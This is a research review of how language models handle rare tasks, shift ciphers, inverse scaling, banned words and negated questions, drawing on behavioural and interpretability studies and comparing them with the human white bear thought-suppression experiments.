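- GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which the web text mentioned about 150 times less often. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%.
- It joined the first letters of a list of words correctly 76% of the time, and the second letters 3% of the time.
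- It multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, with 33% accuracy. When the instruction was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it got every answer wrong.

These results resemble those of Wu and colleagues on base-nine addition, but some of the rare tasks here don't depart from a default. Multiplying and adding, for example, has no standard formula. McCoy and colleagues therefore regard models' difficulty with changed conventions as one case of a broader weakness on rare tasks.

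McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests a more general method, but it still did especially well with a shift of 13. Gemini 1.0 scored zero on rot-13 for both likely and unlikely sentences, so those results can't show whether a sentence's likelihood affects its accuracy.

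Improbable inputs mattered less, as predicted. The clear exception was a task that asked for the birthdays of public figures, where a model can only have learned the answer from training text about that person. Rare inputs can even be easier. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025), models counted rare letters in random strings 3% to 14% more accurately than common ones. The paper proposes that a common letter such as "e" carries more associations from training, which interfere with counting.

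All of these comparisons rely on tasks that are common or rare on the web, and such tasks may differ in other ways. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports an experiment that controlled frequency by mixing examples of a special task into training text at chosen rates. Of the models trained, which had between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, only the larger ones learned the rare tasks. Frequency therefore affects what a model learns, but larger models can learn from rarer examples, so GPT-4's gaps may not be a good guide to those of today's much stronger models.

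### A reasoning model and the ceiling on its scores

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model whose extra training might have removed a text predictor's bias toward likely answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tests. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. It did nearly as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 did on ordinary ones, but it was still more accurate when the answer was likely.

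With o1-preview, the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. It scored 99.9% on second-letter acronyms, where GPT-4 had scored 3%, and 100% on first-letter acronyms. Its scores on the common and rare versions of four other tasks were also similar.

One task can be harder than another even if a model scores close to 100% on both. Suppose a model makes errors five times as often on the rare version of a task as on the common version. If it fails on 10% of the common examples, it will fail on 50% of the rare ones, and the difference will be easy to see. If it fails on 0.1% of the common examples, it will fail on 0.5% of the rare ones, and it will still get a perfect score on a test of 100 rare examples about 60% of the time. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. Gemini's zeros on rot-13 are an example of the opposite problem, a floor effect.

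To avoid ceiling effects, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1-preview lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters. It now did substantially better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. They also tested ciphers on less likely sentences. The model had decoded ordinary sentences about equally well in rot-13 and in the rare shift of 12, but it decoded the unlikely ones better in rot-13. Bayes' rule would predict this, because the model can fill in what it misreads when the message is ordinary English but not when it is nonsense, so ordinary messages hide its weaker grasp of the rare cipher.

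### What thinking tokens add

OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users but reported its length in tokens. The number of these "thinking tokens" is another measure of a task's difficulty, and it can differ between tasks even when the model's accuracy is the same.

On all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens on rare shifts than on rot-13, and on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost the same within each pair. Token counts were nearly equal for the other three pairs of tasks. One of those pairs was sorting, where accuracy differed once the lists became harder, so equal token counts on easy examples don't guarantee that two tasks are equally hard in general.

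Later research supports the use of token counts, within limits. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that mixes several kinds of thinking, average token use rose steadily with question difficulty in essentially every model. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, used more tokens on written sums that require a carry, which also take people longer. Reasoning models also use more tokens on information that conflicts with familiar associations, according to work cited in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), and handling such information is close to what an anti-default task requires.

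A longer answer doesn't always mean a harder question. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that three reasoning models used more tokens as puzzles grew more complex, but past a certain point they used fewer and failed to solve the puzzles. Comparing answer lengths between models is even riskier. On *OckBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3.5-9B used an average of 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% of answers right, while a much larger model from the same family used 26,200 and got 67.5%.

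Some of the reasoning may also be unnecessary, so *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures difficulty by the shortest initial part of the reasoning that is enough for a correct answer. It finds this part by cutting the text off after each step and checking what the model would answer. Outsiders couldn't do this with o1-preview because its reasoning was hidden. Its extra tokens on rare ciphers may have been steps it needed or repeated checks of an answer it already had. Either way, it processed the two versions differently, which accuracy alone did not reveal.

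### When larger models did worse

If models make these errors because they favor likely text, a model that predicts text better might make more of them. Three entries in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that McKenzie and colleagues ran, test this: *Memo Trap* (the saying that must end in "heavy"), *Resisting Correction* (exact copying of sentences such as the one with "prios") and *Redefine* (π set to 462). In another *Redefine* question, the model must treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit. The correct answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1,107 and answers 1.

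For each question, the organisers compared the probabilities a model gave to two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. In all three tasks, human annotators agreed with the answer key on every question they checked.

On Memo Trap, most model families did steadily worse as size increased, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. On Resisting Correction, small models usually copied the sentence correctly, and larger ones failed more often. This decline was steeper in two instruction-tuned families, which fits the idea that tuning can strengthen a base model's tendencies.

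*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* extended the curves with PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. The last column gives the largest model's accuracy with a solved example in the prompt.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, example added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 57.8% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | 98.4% |
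| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | 69.1% |

The first two curves turned upward again, while Redefine kept falling. In the account of negated questions, small models guess and larger ones do an easier task instead. The proposed explanation for the upturn adds a third stage, in which the largest models can ignore the easier task and follow the instruction. The researchers call this speculative, and it fits Resisting Correction poorly, since the smallest model already scored 92.6%. Copying may be easy for a model with weak expectations about what comes next.

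The recovery was also incomplete, because without a solved example the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on all three tasks and chose the familiar ending on Memo Trap more than half the time. Adding one solved example raised its accuracy by 16 to 25 percentage points, so much of the failure came from how the model interpreted the task rather than from an inability to do it.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) retested these tasks, varying reasoning length instead of model size. On Resisting Correction, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini all improved as they reasoned longer. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. On Redefine, Claude Sonnet 4 improved and the other two scored about the same. These results don't show whether larger models still do worse, because the retest did not compare models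 of different sizes within a family.

### The missing tests of newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of likely and unlikely sentences on models from 2025 or 2026, and a 2025 poster by McCoy still presented the 2024 results. The closest evidence concerns rare ciphers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than the Caesar cipher. However, o4-mini did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model without that kind of reasoning training.

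In April 2026, Sweigart sent several chatbots a message in rot-13 that asked them to address the writer as Christopher if they understood it (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). OpenAI's Instant 5.2, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 3 Pro all did. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no answer because a safety filter paused the chat, so the test doesn't show whether it could decode the message. The message was ordinary English in the most common cipher, a combination that McCoy and colleagues found relatively easy for older models too.

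The strongest models of December 2026 might well score close to 100% on the original sentences, as o1-preview did on acronyms, so a simple rerun would leave little room to measure differences. A more informative test would use long strings of nonsense and rare shifts, stop the models from running code, and record how many thinking tokens they use.

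## Being told not to use a word

A negative constraint forbids the most probable answer by name, so the prompt identifies which answer is wrong. The prompt had no such constraint when GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own". Rana tested the simplest case, in which a prompt calls for a one-word answer and forbids the obvious one. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open assistant from 2024 made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

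Some of the 2,500 prompts are idioms with the last word missing, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the ___". Others ask for facts ("The chemical symbol for gold is ___") or common sense ("You use scissors to ___ paper"). For another group, Rana picked target words first and had a language model write prompts that lead to them with varying certainty. The model answered each prompt 16 times under the ban, giving 40,000 answers.

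### Semantic pressure

The semantic pressure of a prompt, written P₀, is the probability that the model gives the target word before anyone forbids it. Rana adds up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", and counts only cases where the word ends there, so that "cutting" doesn't count as "cut". The fitted relationship between pressure and the probability of a violation is:

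P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At a pressure of 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.67 and the probability of a violation is about 6%. At 0.9, the expression is −0.47 and the probability is 39%. Each increase of 0.1 in pressure multiplies the odds of a violation by about 1.3. The table compares the curve with the measured rates.

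| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Curve at midpoint | Measured violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 6% | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 11% | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 17% | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 27% | 21.9% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 39% | 43.9% |

The curve is smoother than the data. Measured violations hardly change between the third and fourth rows, but double in the last. Part of that jump may come from prompts with a pressure close to 1, where the curve gives 45%.

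The ban prevented roughly half of the uses of the target word. The model used the word in 44% of its answers to those prompts, and would have used it in at least 80% without the ban.

The rows may also differ in more than pressure. If "Au" is forbidden, no correct chemical symbol for gold remains, so the model must either break the rule or give a wrong or evasive answer. High-pressure prompts often have only one acceptable answer, so some violations could come from the lack of an alternative rather than from the strength of the default. Banning words that have close synonyms would help separate these two causes.

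### Looking inside the model

Qwen2.5-7B processes text in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. At each position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to those numbers. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, such as the words of the ban. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and often adds associations learned in training. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

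Rana used three methods to find out where the ban succeeds or fails. The logit lens applies the final conversion early, to the list as it stands after an intermediate layer, and so shows which word the model would favor if it stopped there. Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the list is a sum, which makes it possible to calculate how many points each part of each layer adds to the target word's score. Both methods show failures and successes separating in layers 22 to 27. These are the average contributions of the last layer for prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8:

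| Part of layer 27 | Successes (465) | Failures (438) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −1.18 | −0.78 |
| Feed-forward | +9.66 | +12.43 |

In both groups, attention lowers the forbidden word's score and the feed-forward part raises it. In failures, attention lowers it by 0.40 points less and the feed-forward part raises it by 2.77 points more. If the other words' scores stayed the same, this combined difference of 3.17 points would multiply the forbidden word's odds by about 24. However, the feed-forward part can also raise the scores of competing words, and probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

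The third method, activation patching, is an experiment rather than a measurement. The researcher runs the model on a prompt with and without the ban, storing the residual stream from the run without it. The researcher then repeats the run with the ban, but replaces the residual stream at one layer with the stored one. If the ban has already affected the stream at that layer, the replacement should undo some of the ban's effect on the answer.

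Rana did this for 250 prompts, 50 from each row of the first table. Replacements in layers 0 to 17 changed the target word's probability by less than one percentage point. Replacements in layers 26 and 27 raised it by 24 to 38 points in successes, where the ban had been lowering it. In failures they lowered it by 11 to 14 points, so the ban had, on average, made the forbidden word more likely. That average gives extra weight to prompts with low and medium pressure, whereas about 70% of violations in the full set came from prompts with a pressure above 0.8.

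How late the effect appears is more informative than how large it is at the end. Replacing everything after the last layer would reproduce the answer the model gives without a ban, so a large effect there is expected.

Part of the gap between failures and successes also follows from the definition of failure. Among prompts of similar pressure, the ban lowered the target word's probability by 0.63 less in failures than in successes. Suppose two prompts both have a pressure of 0.95, and the ban leaves the word at 0.90 in one and 0.10 in the other. The model will usually use the word in the first case and avoid it in the second. Sorting prompts into failures and successes therefore largely sorts them by how well the ban worked. The scores have the same problem, since a word the model chooses must have gained its higher score somewhere in the model. The definition doesn't determine where, so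 it is still informative that the difference arises in this model's late layers, mostly in their feed-forward parts.

### Did naming the word cause the failures?

The instruction "Do not say Paris" contains the word "Paris". According to the priming hypothesis, this mention makes the model more likely to say the word, so the instruction itself causes the violation.

In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Rana attributed 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) to priming. Rana counted a failure as priming if the model attended more to the banned word than to "do not", or if the ban had raised the word's probability. In one example, the model had to complete "By the ___" without using "book". It attended almost three times as much to "book" in the instruction as to the negation, and answered "book". Rana advised users to avoid naming forbidden words, for example by writing "Do not mention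 any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris", but had not tested this advice.

An 87.5% share of failures looked like strong evidence only because nobody had checked how often the same signs appear when the model obeys. In the corrected version, from November 2026, Rana reports the attention pattern in 90% of failures and 93% of successes. The model apparently processes such instructions this way whether or not it follows them, so the pattern can't explain the failures.

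The other sign does differ between failures and successes. The ban raised the target word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Naming a word can therefore make a model more likely to use it, but in most failures the ban lowered the word's probability by too little to keep the model from using it. Rana now describes most failures as suppression that never takes effect in the final layers.

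Even the difference between 27% and 13% probably overstates the role of priming, again because of how failure is defined. A word whose probability has risen is more likely to appear, so these cases are overrepresented among the failures. This matters most at low pressure. If a word had a probability of 1% before the ban and the model then uses it, something has probably made it more likely. The mention in the ban is an obvious candidate, but a ban that randomly raised some words' probabilities and lowered others' would produce the same pattern.

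The rerun also fixed several technical errors:

- The prompts had lacked the formatting that tells an assistant model where a user's message begins and ends.
- The patching code had reused stored states that earlier replacements had already changed.
- The confidence intervals had treated 16 answers to the same prompt as if they came from 16 different prompts.

These errors affected the internal results much more than the behavioral ones. Violations ranged from 9% to 46% across the pressure groups in the first version and from 5% to 44% in the second. In the first version, attention opposed the forbidden word more strongly in failures than in successes, but the corrected figures show the reverse. The feed-forward contribution was four times as large in failures as in successes in the first version, and is about 1.3 times as large in the second. In one of the original examples, a ban on "Real",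 the currency of Brazil, supposedly lowered the word's probability by 0.92 to 0.82, which is impossible because the probability would have had to start at 1.74. The likely cause is that the first version counted overlapping answers, such as "Real" with and without a full stop, more than once.

### The white bear experiment

The priming hypothesis resembles a famous claim about people, that trying not to think of something brings it to mind. The classic evidence is an experiment in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), by Wegner, Schneider and colleagues. They asked 34 students to speak their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell if one came to mind. In another five-minute period, the students had to try to think of a white bear. Half the students did the tasks in the opposite order.

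While trying not to think of the bear, the students rang the bell or mentioned the bear between six and seven times on average, more than once a minute. In the period when they were supposed to think of it, those who had suppressed the thought first rang the bell or mentioned the bear 22.1 times, compared with 16.4 for those who had not. This increase is called the rebound effect. Still, the students thought of the bear far less while suppressing the thought than while trying to think of it.

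In a second experiment, the researchers told some participants to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. The later count was 34.1 after ordinary suppression, 21.0 after suppression with the Volkswagen and 15.5 with no earlier suppression. Wegner and colleagues proposed that people who search for distractions link the bear to everything they try, from the light switch to the furniture, and are later reminded of it by these things, whereas a single distraction creates fewer reminders.

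Wegner later proposed a different account, called ironic process theory. One mental process deliberately looks for something else to think about, while another automatically checks for the unwanted thought. Only the first takes effort, so a busy or tired person may be left with just the second, which keeps the thought easy to bring to mind.

*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies of what happens when people are told not to think about something. People who had no other task thought of the forbidden subject less than people told to concentrate on it, by 1.38 standard deviations. When they also had to do something demanding, such as remembering a string of digits, they thought of it more, by 0.34 standard deviations. The rebound after they stopped suppressing the thought was small (0.19 standard deviations) and no longer statistically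 significant after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

Even for people, the popular version of the white bear effect is overstated. Niczyporuk points out in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025) that the rebound was reversed in 46% of the cases that Wang and colleagues analysed. In a different kind of experiment, people learn pairs of words and then practise blocking out the second word when they see the first. They later remember the blocked words less well than words they had not practised. The instruction in the white bear experiment is also vague, according to *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, because a person can "try not to think" of something by blocking all thoughts, by choosing a substitute or by letting the mind wander.

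### Does the comparison fit language models?

Wegner's students had to avoid a thought, while Rana's model, Qwen, only had to avoid a word. A person asked to complete "By the ___" without saying "book" will almost certainly think of "book" but can still say something else. The failures in Rana's test are therefore not white bear failures. The closer parallel would be a model that avoids the word but still represents the forbidden concept internally.

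Models can represent a subject internally without writing about it. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes a test in which models had to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated subject such as aquariums. They copied the sentence either way, and the internal representation of aquariums became active when they were told to think about aquariums.

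*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on prompts that forbid a word. A typical prompt asks for text about a trip to Paris and adds "Do not mention the Eiffel." Up to 1,024 tokens of other text follow, and the researchers then measure the probability of the forbidden word. They report that the word is more likely soon after the ban than after the longest stretches of other text, and call this ironic rebound. GPT-OSS-20B, the newest of the larger models, showed little or none.

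This comparison can't separate the effect of banning a word from the effect of mentioning it. Language models often repeat words that appeared recently, and a sentence recommending the Eiffel Tower might raise the word's probability as much as a sentence banning it. The test needs a control version that names the word without forbidding it. The ban also stays in force throughout the test, whereas the human rebound occurs after the experimenter has lifted it.

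Ramnauth and Scassellati included such a control in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026). They combined 136 short writing tasks, such as "Describe an arctic environment", with five conditions: no added instruction, a request to include the concept, a ban on it, a ban that describes it without naming it ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), and a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal numbers whether a concept is present. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

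The probes could usually still detect a concept when the model had avoided mentioning it. At the final layer, looking only at the positions of the words that refer to the concept, the average probe score was 0.87 when the prompt asked for the concept, 0.85 when it banned it and 0.26 when it left it out. Bans that only described the concept gave intermediate scores in all three models tested:

| Model | Concept absent | Described in a ban | Requested by name |
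|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

If banning a concept made it more active than asking for it, the scores under the ban would be the highest. They are not, so Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that they did not find the strong form of the white bear effect, although a few attention components and some early layers did respond more to the ban. They did find that the concept remains recoverable, but this weaker result is unsurprising, because the words of the ban are still in the prompt and a model that didn't represent them could not obey it. A probe also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

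They also report that forbidden concepts influenced the text of compliant answers. On a scale of similarity to the concept, texts written under a ban scored 0.012 higher than texts written without one. But banning an unrelated concept, such as flowers instead of white bears, had a larger effect. Those texts averaged 0.299, compared with 0.284 under the relevant ban and 0.275 with no ban. The shift is therefore poor evidence that suppressing a concept makes it influence the text. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers removed texts that named the forbidden concept from the relevant-ban group but not from the other two.

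That removal also explains the reported violation rate of zero. The group with the ban contains 375 texts, and the group without it contains 408. If all 33 missing texts broke the rule, the true rate was about 8%, not much below the 10% of texts that mentioned the concept when there was no ban.

Ironic process theory has also appeared in research on reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) concerns models that are given an answer and must write the reasoning for it without revealing it. The paper proposes that such a model has to keep checking its words against the answer, and that this biases the reasoning even when the answer never appears. The suggested remedy, which resembles the red Volkswagen, is to give the model a plan for the structure of its text instead of a prohibition. The monitoring process is an interpretation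 of the results, though. A model could follow a plan more easily for simpler reasons, such as having a clear instruction about what to write.

### Three ways to forbid words in Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using the most obvious related words. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The player nearly always has something acceptable to say in this task, unlike in a request for the symbol for gold.

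The researchers enforced the rule in three ways. The simplest was to list the forbidden words in the prompt and tell the model not to use them or any word with the same root.

The second was to block words during generation, by setting the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity so the model could not choose them. One variant blocked a fixed list of tokens from the start, which could be drastic. For the exclamation *accipicchia*, the forbidden phrase *per la miseria* includes the Italian for "for" and "the", and the program blocked 2,171 tokens. The other variant let the model write freely, checked each finished word, and went back to replace it if it broke the rule.

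The third way changed the model's internal representations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each forbidden word, the researchers found the feature that responded most strongly to it, and they pushed the model's activity away from those features while the model wrote. The prompt for this method did not mention the forbidden words.

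The table gives the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules, which also required leaving out the word to be guessed.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0 | 24.7 | 34.0 |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2 | 72.2 | 97.4 |
| Fixed list of blocked tokens | 98.5 | 82.5 | 92.3 |
| Each word checked when finished | 96.4 | 82.0 | 87.1 |
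| Altered representations | 55.7 | not tested | not tested |

Gemma used a forbidden word in 52.1% of its descriptions without the ban, and in 2.6% when the prompt listed all the forbidden words. This drop is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the priming hypothesis, though priming could still account for some of the remaining violations.

Reasoning made a big difference to GPT-OSS-20B when the ban was in the prompt. But Rana's Qwen model gave one-word answers with no room to consider alternatives, so its violation rates are a poor guide to how a current reasoning model would handle the same ban.

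Blocking tokens made it almost impossible to use the forbidden words, so most remaining errors were of another kind. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning gave away the word to be guessed in 17.5% of its descriptions, compared with 3.1% when the ban was in the prompt. The instructions had not told it to avoid that word.

Altering the representations was the least reliable method, and even its low score may overstate how well it worked. Of the descriptions written this way that people later read, 45% switched out of Italian, mostly into English, French or Spanish. A description in English can easily avoid a list of Italian words while still using the concepts behind them.

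Besides following the rules, a model has to describe the target well enough for people to guess it. People guessed the target from the models' descriptions 38% of the time with blocked tokens, 31% with altered representations and 23% with a ban in the prompt. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking tokens pushes a model towards more precise paraphrases, while a model that has read the ban becomes too cautious. There were only about 60 descriptions each for token blocking and the prompt ban, so chance could explain much of the difference between them, and some of the successful guesses may have come from descriptions that gave the answer away.

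People were much better at describing the words. Other people guessed correctly from 95% of spontaneous descriptions and 85% of carefully written ones. Of the spontaneous descriptions, 82.1% avoided both the forbidden words and their related forms, compared with 97.5% of the carefully written ones. Most violations used a related form rather than the forbidden word itself. People followed the rule less often than Gemma with a ban in its prompt when they answered spontaneously, and about as often as GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning when they wrote carefully.

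## Questions with "not" in them

The question "What is not the capital of Spain?" requires the model to work out which answer to avoid, whereas a ban names the forbidden word. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested negated sentences on BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. BERT's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found that larger open models completed negated facts wrongly more often than smaller ones did. They also found that only the latest instruction-tuned models of the time scored above chance on questions about what follows from a negated sentence.

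### The same question with and without "not"

Yoon and colleagues built a much larger test for current models, with 105,048 pairs of questions that differ only in a negation. They took the questions from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and pictures. They negated the questions in four ways, using "not" (as in "What is not the capital of India?"), "never", "by no means" or a contraction such as "isn't".

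The scoring has three steps, and each covers only the cases that passed the step before:

1. Is the answer to the original question correct?
2. Does the answer change when the question is negative? The percentage of cases in which it does is the answer change rate.
3. Does the new answer belong to the same category as the old one, such as cities?

| Model | Original answer correct | Answer changed | Same category |
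|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

The eight models repeated a correct original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. When the models changed their answers, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, the reverse of what Truong and colleagues had found in older models.

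Written reasoning could make a large difference here, but Yoon and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 used it, so the reported rates may not apply to the same models with reasoning switched on.

### Why confident answers are harder to replace

Across the six open models, a model was more likely to repeat its original answer when it had given that answer a high probability. The further ahead "Madrid" starts, the more "not" has to lower its score, even though a model that gives "Madrid" a high probability should also be best at identifying what to exclude. Similarly, a ban on a word fails more often when the model is more likely to use that word by default.

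Familiarity may also contribute, because models are likely to be most confident on well-known questions, where a "not" looks most like a typing error.

To find out what "not" does inside a model, Yoon and colleagues used activation patching and related methods, mainly on Gemma 3 12B and mainly on cases where it did change its answer. They describe a process with four stages:

1. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the words that indicate what kind of answer the question wants, such as "the capital of".
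2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information on to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. There it shifts the model's internal state in nearly the same direction for every question, so the shift alone can't specify a new answer.
3. Some attention heads (the separate units of the attention part) normally fetch "Madrid" by attending to "Spain", and they now attend to "Spain" less. Other heads add support for city names in general.
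4. Neurons in the feed-forward part favour particular cities, such as Paris.

The researchers tested the later stages by resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the original question. This moved the model's preference 35% of the way back to the original answer, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads and neurons. The shift in stage 2 is less certain to be general, because subtracting it brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases in Gemma 3 12B but had much less effect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

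The neurons in stage 4 tend to favour the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. This usually helps, because an answer like Paris is correct for "What is not the capital of X?" unless X is France. The answer change rate was lower when the original answer was the model's usual choice under negation than when it was not, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

The same process occurred in failures but was weaker. One head in Gemma 3 12B cut its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, and from 38% to 17% when it failed. Doubling the changes in the 256 neurons stopped the repetition in 41% of failed cases. The doubling worked mainly by suppressing the original answer, although the researchers describe these neurons as promoting alternatives. In cases where the model had already succeeded, doubling made the original answer almost 4,000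 times less likely on average, and also made the alternative about three times less likely.

These experiments show that a stronger correction can fix some failures, but not that confident answers are harder to correct because the model retrieves them more strongly. In all four models examined, the relevant attention heads gave the original answer no more measured support in failures than in successes.

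Yoon and colleagues contrast this process with psychological accounts of negation, in which a person first represents the fact that Madrid is the capital and then uses it to decide what to exclude. In the models, knowing the original answer mostly interferes with answering the negated question. They relied on earlier research for the human side and tested no people themselves, and they note that later studies suggest the two steps may overlap in people.

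### Training a stronger correction

If the correction is too weak, training could strengthen it, and more so for confident answers. Yoon and colleagues call their method Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It takes the change that "not" already makes to a model's scores and multiplies it:

target score = original score + β × (score with "not" − original score)

The method uses the smallest β, starting from 1, at which some other answer beats the original one by as much as the original one used to beat its nearest rival. With these invented scores, β is 2.25:

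| Answer | Original question | With "not" | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 10 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Barcelona | 6 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Paris | 5 | 7 | 9.5 |

"Madrid" was originally four points ahead of "Barcelona", so in the target "Paris" is four points ahead of "Madrid". Training moves the model's probabilities towards the target, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on about 15,000 pairs from one of the factual benchmarks. They compared ALiT with three standard methods: imitating an alternative answer, lowering the probability of the original answer (unlikelihood training), and learning to prefer an alternative over the original (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). The table gives results on the other five benchmarks. Variety is the percentage of answers in a category that differ from the most common answer.

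| Training | Answer changed | Same category | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Imitation | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

DPO had the highest answer change rate, but almost half of its new answers were of the wrong kind. Imitation taught the model to rely on a stock answer. On the benchmark used for training, a single answer made up about 92% of responses in an average category. Where the model had to avoid that kind of stock answer, imitation lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%. ALiT raised it to 40.2%, although this figure is hard to reconcile with ALiT's much higher overall rates.

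ALiT had little effect on general ability, lowering the average on four ordinary benchmarks from 78.0% to 77.7%. A small amount of training on one set of facts carried over to logic problems and pictures, so the model probably already had most of what it needed to handle "not". Kassner and Schütze saw something similar in BERT, which failed to learn negation from text alone but could tell true sentences from false ones perfectly after being trained to do so.

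### A shortcut that competes with "not"

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also conclude that models register negation but fail to act on it. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", and compared the scores of a right answer ("mammal") and a wrong one ("frog"). The models scored the right answer higher in 92% to 97% of cases without the negation, but in only 45% to 58% with it.

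Adding the negation still moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases, but often by too little to change the answer.

The researchers traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which responds to "amphibian" by promoting "frog" as if "not" were absent. To test this, they let the last position in the prompt attend only to itself and the first token from a chosen layer onward. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. The gains may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts. Even with this change, about a third of the answers were wrong.

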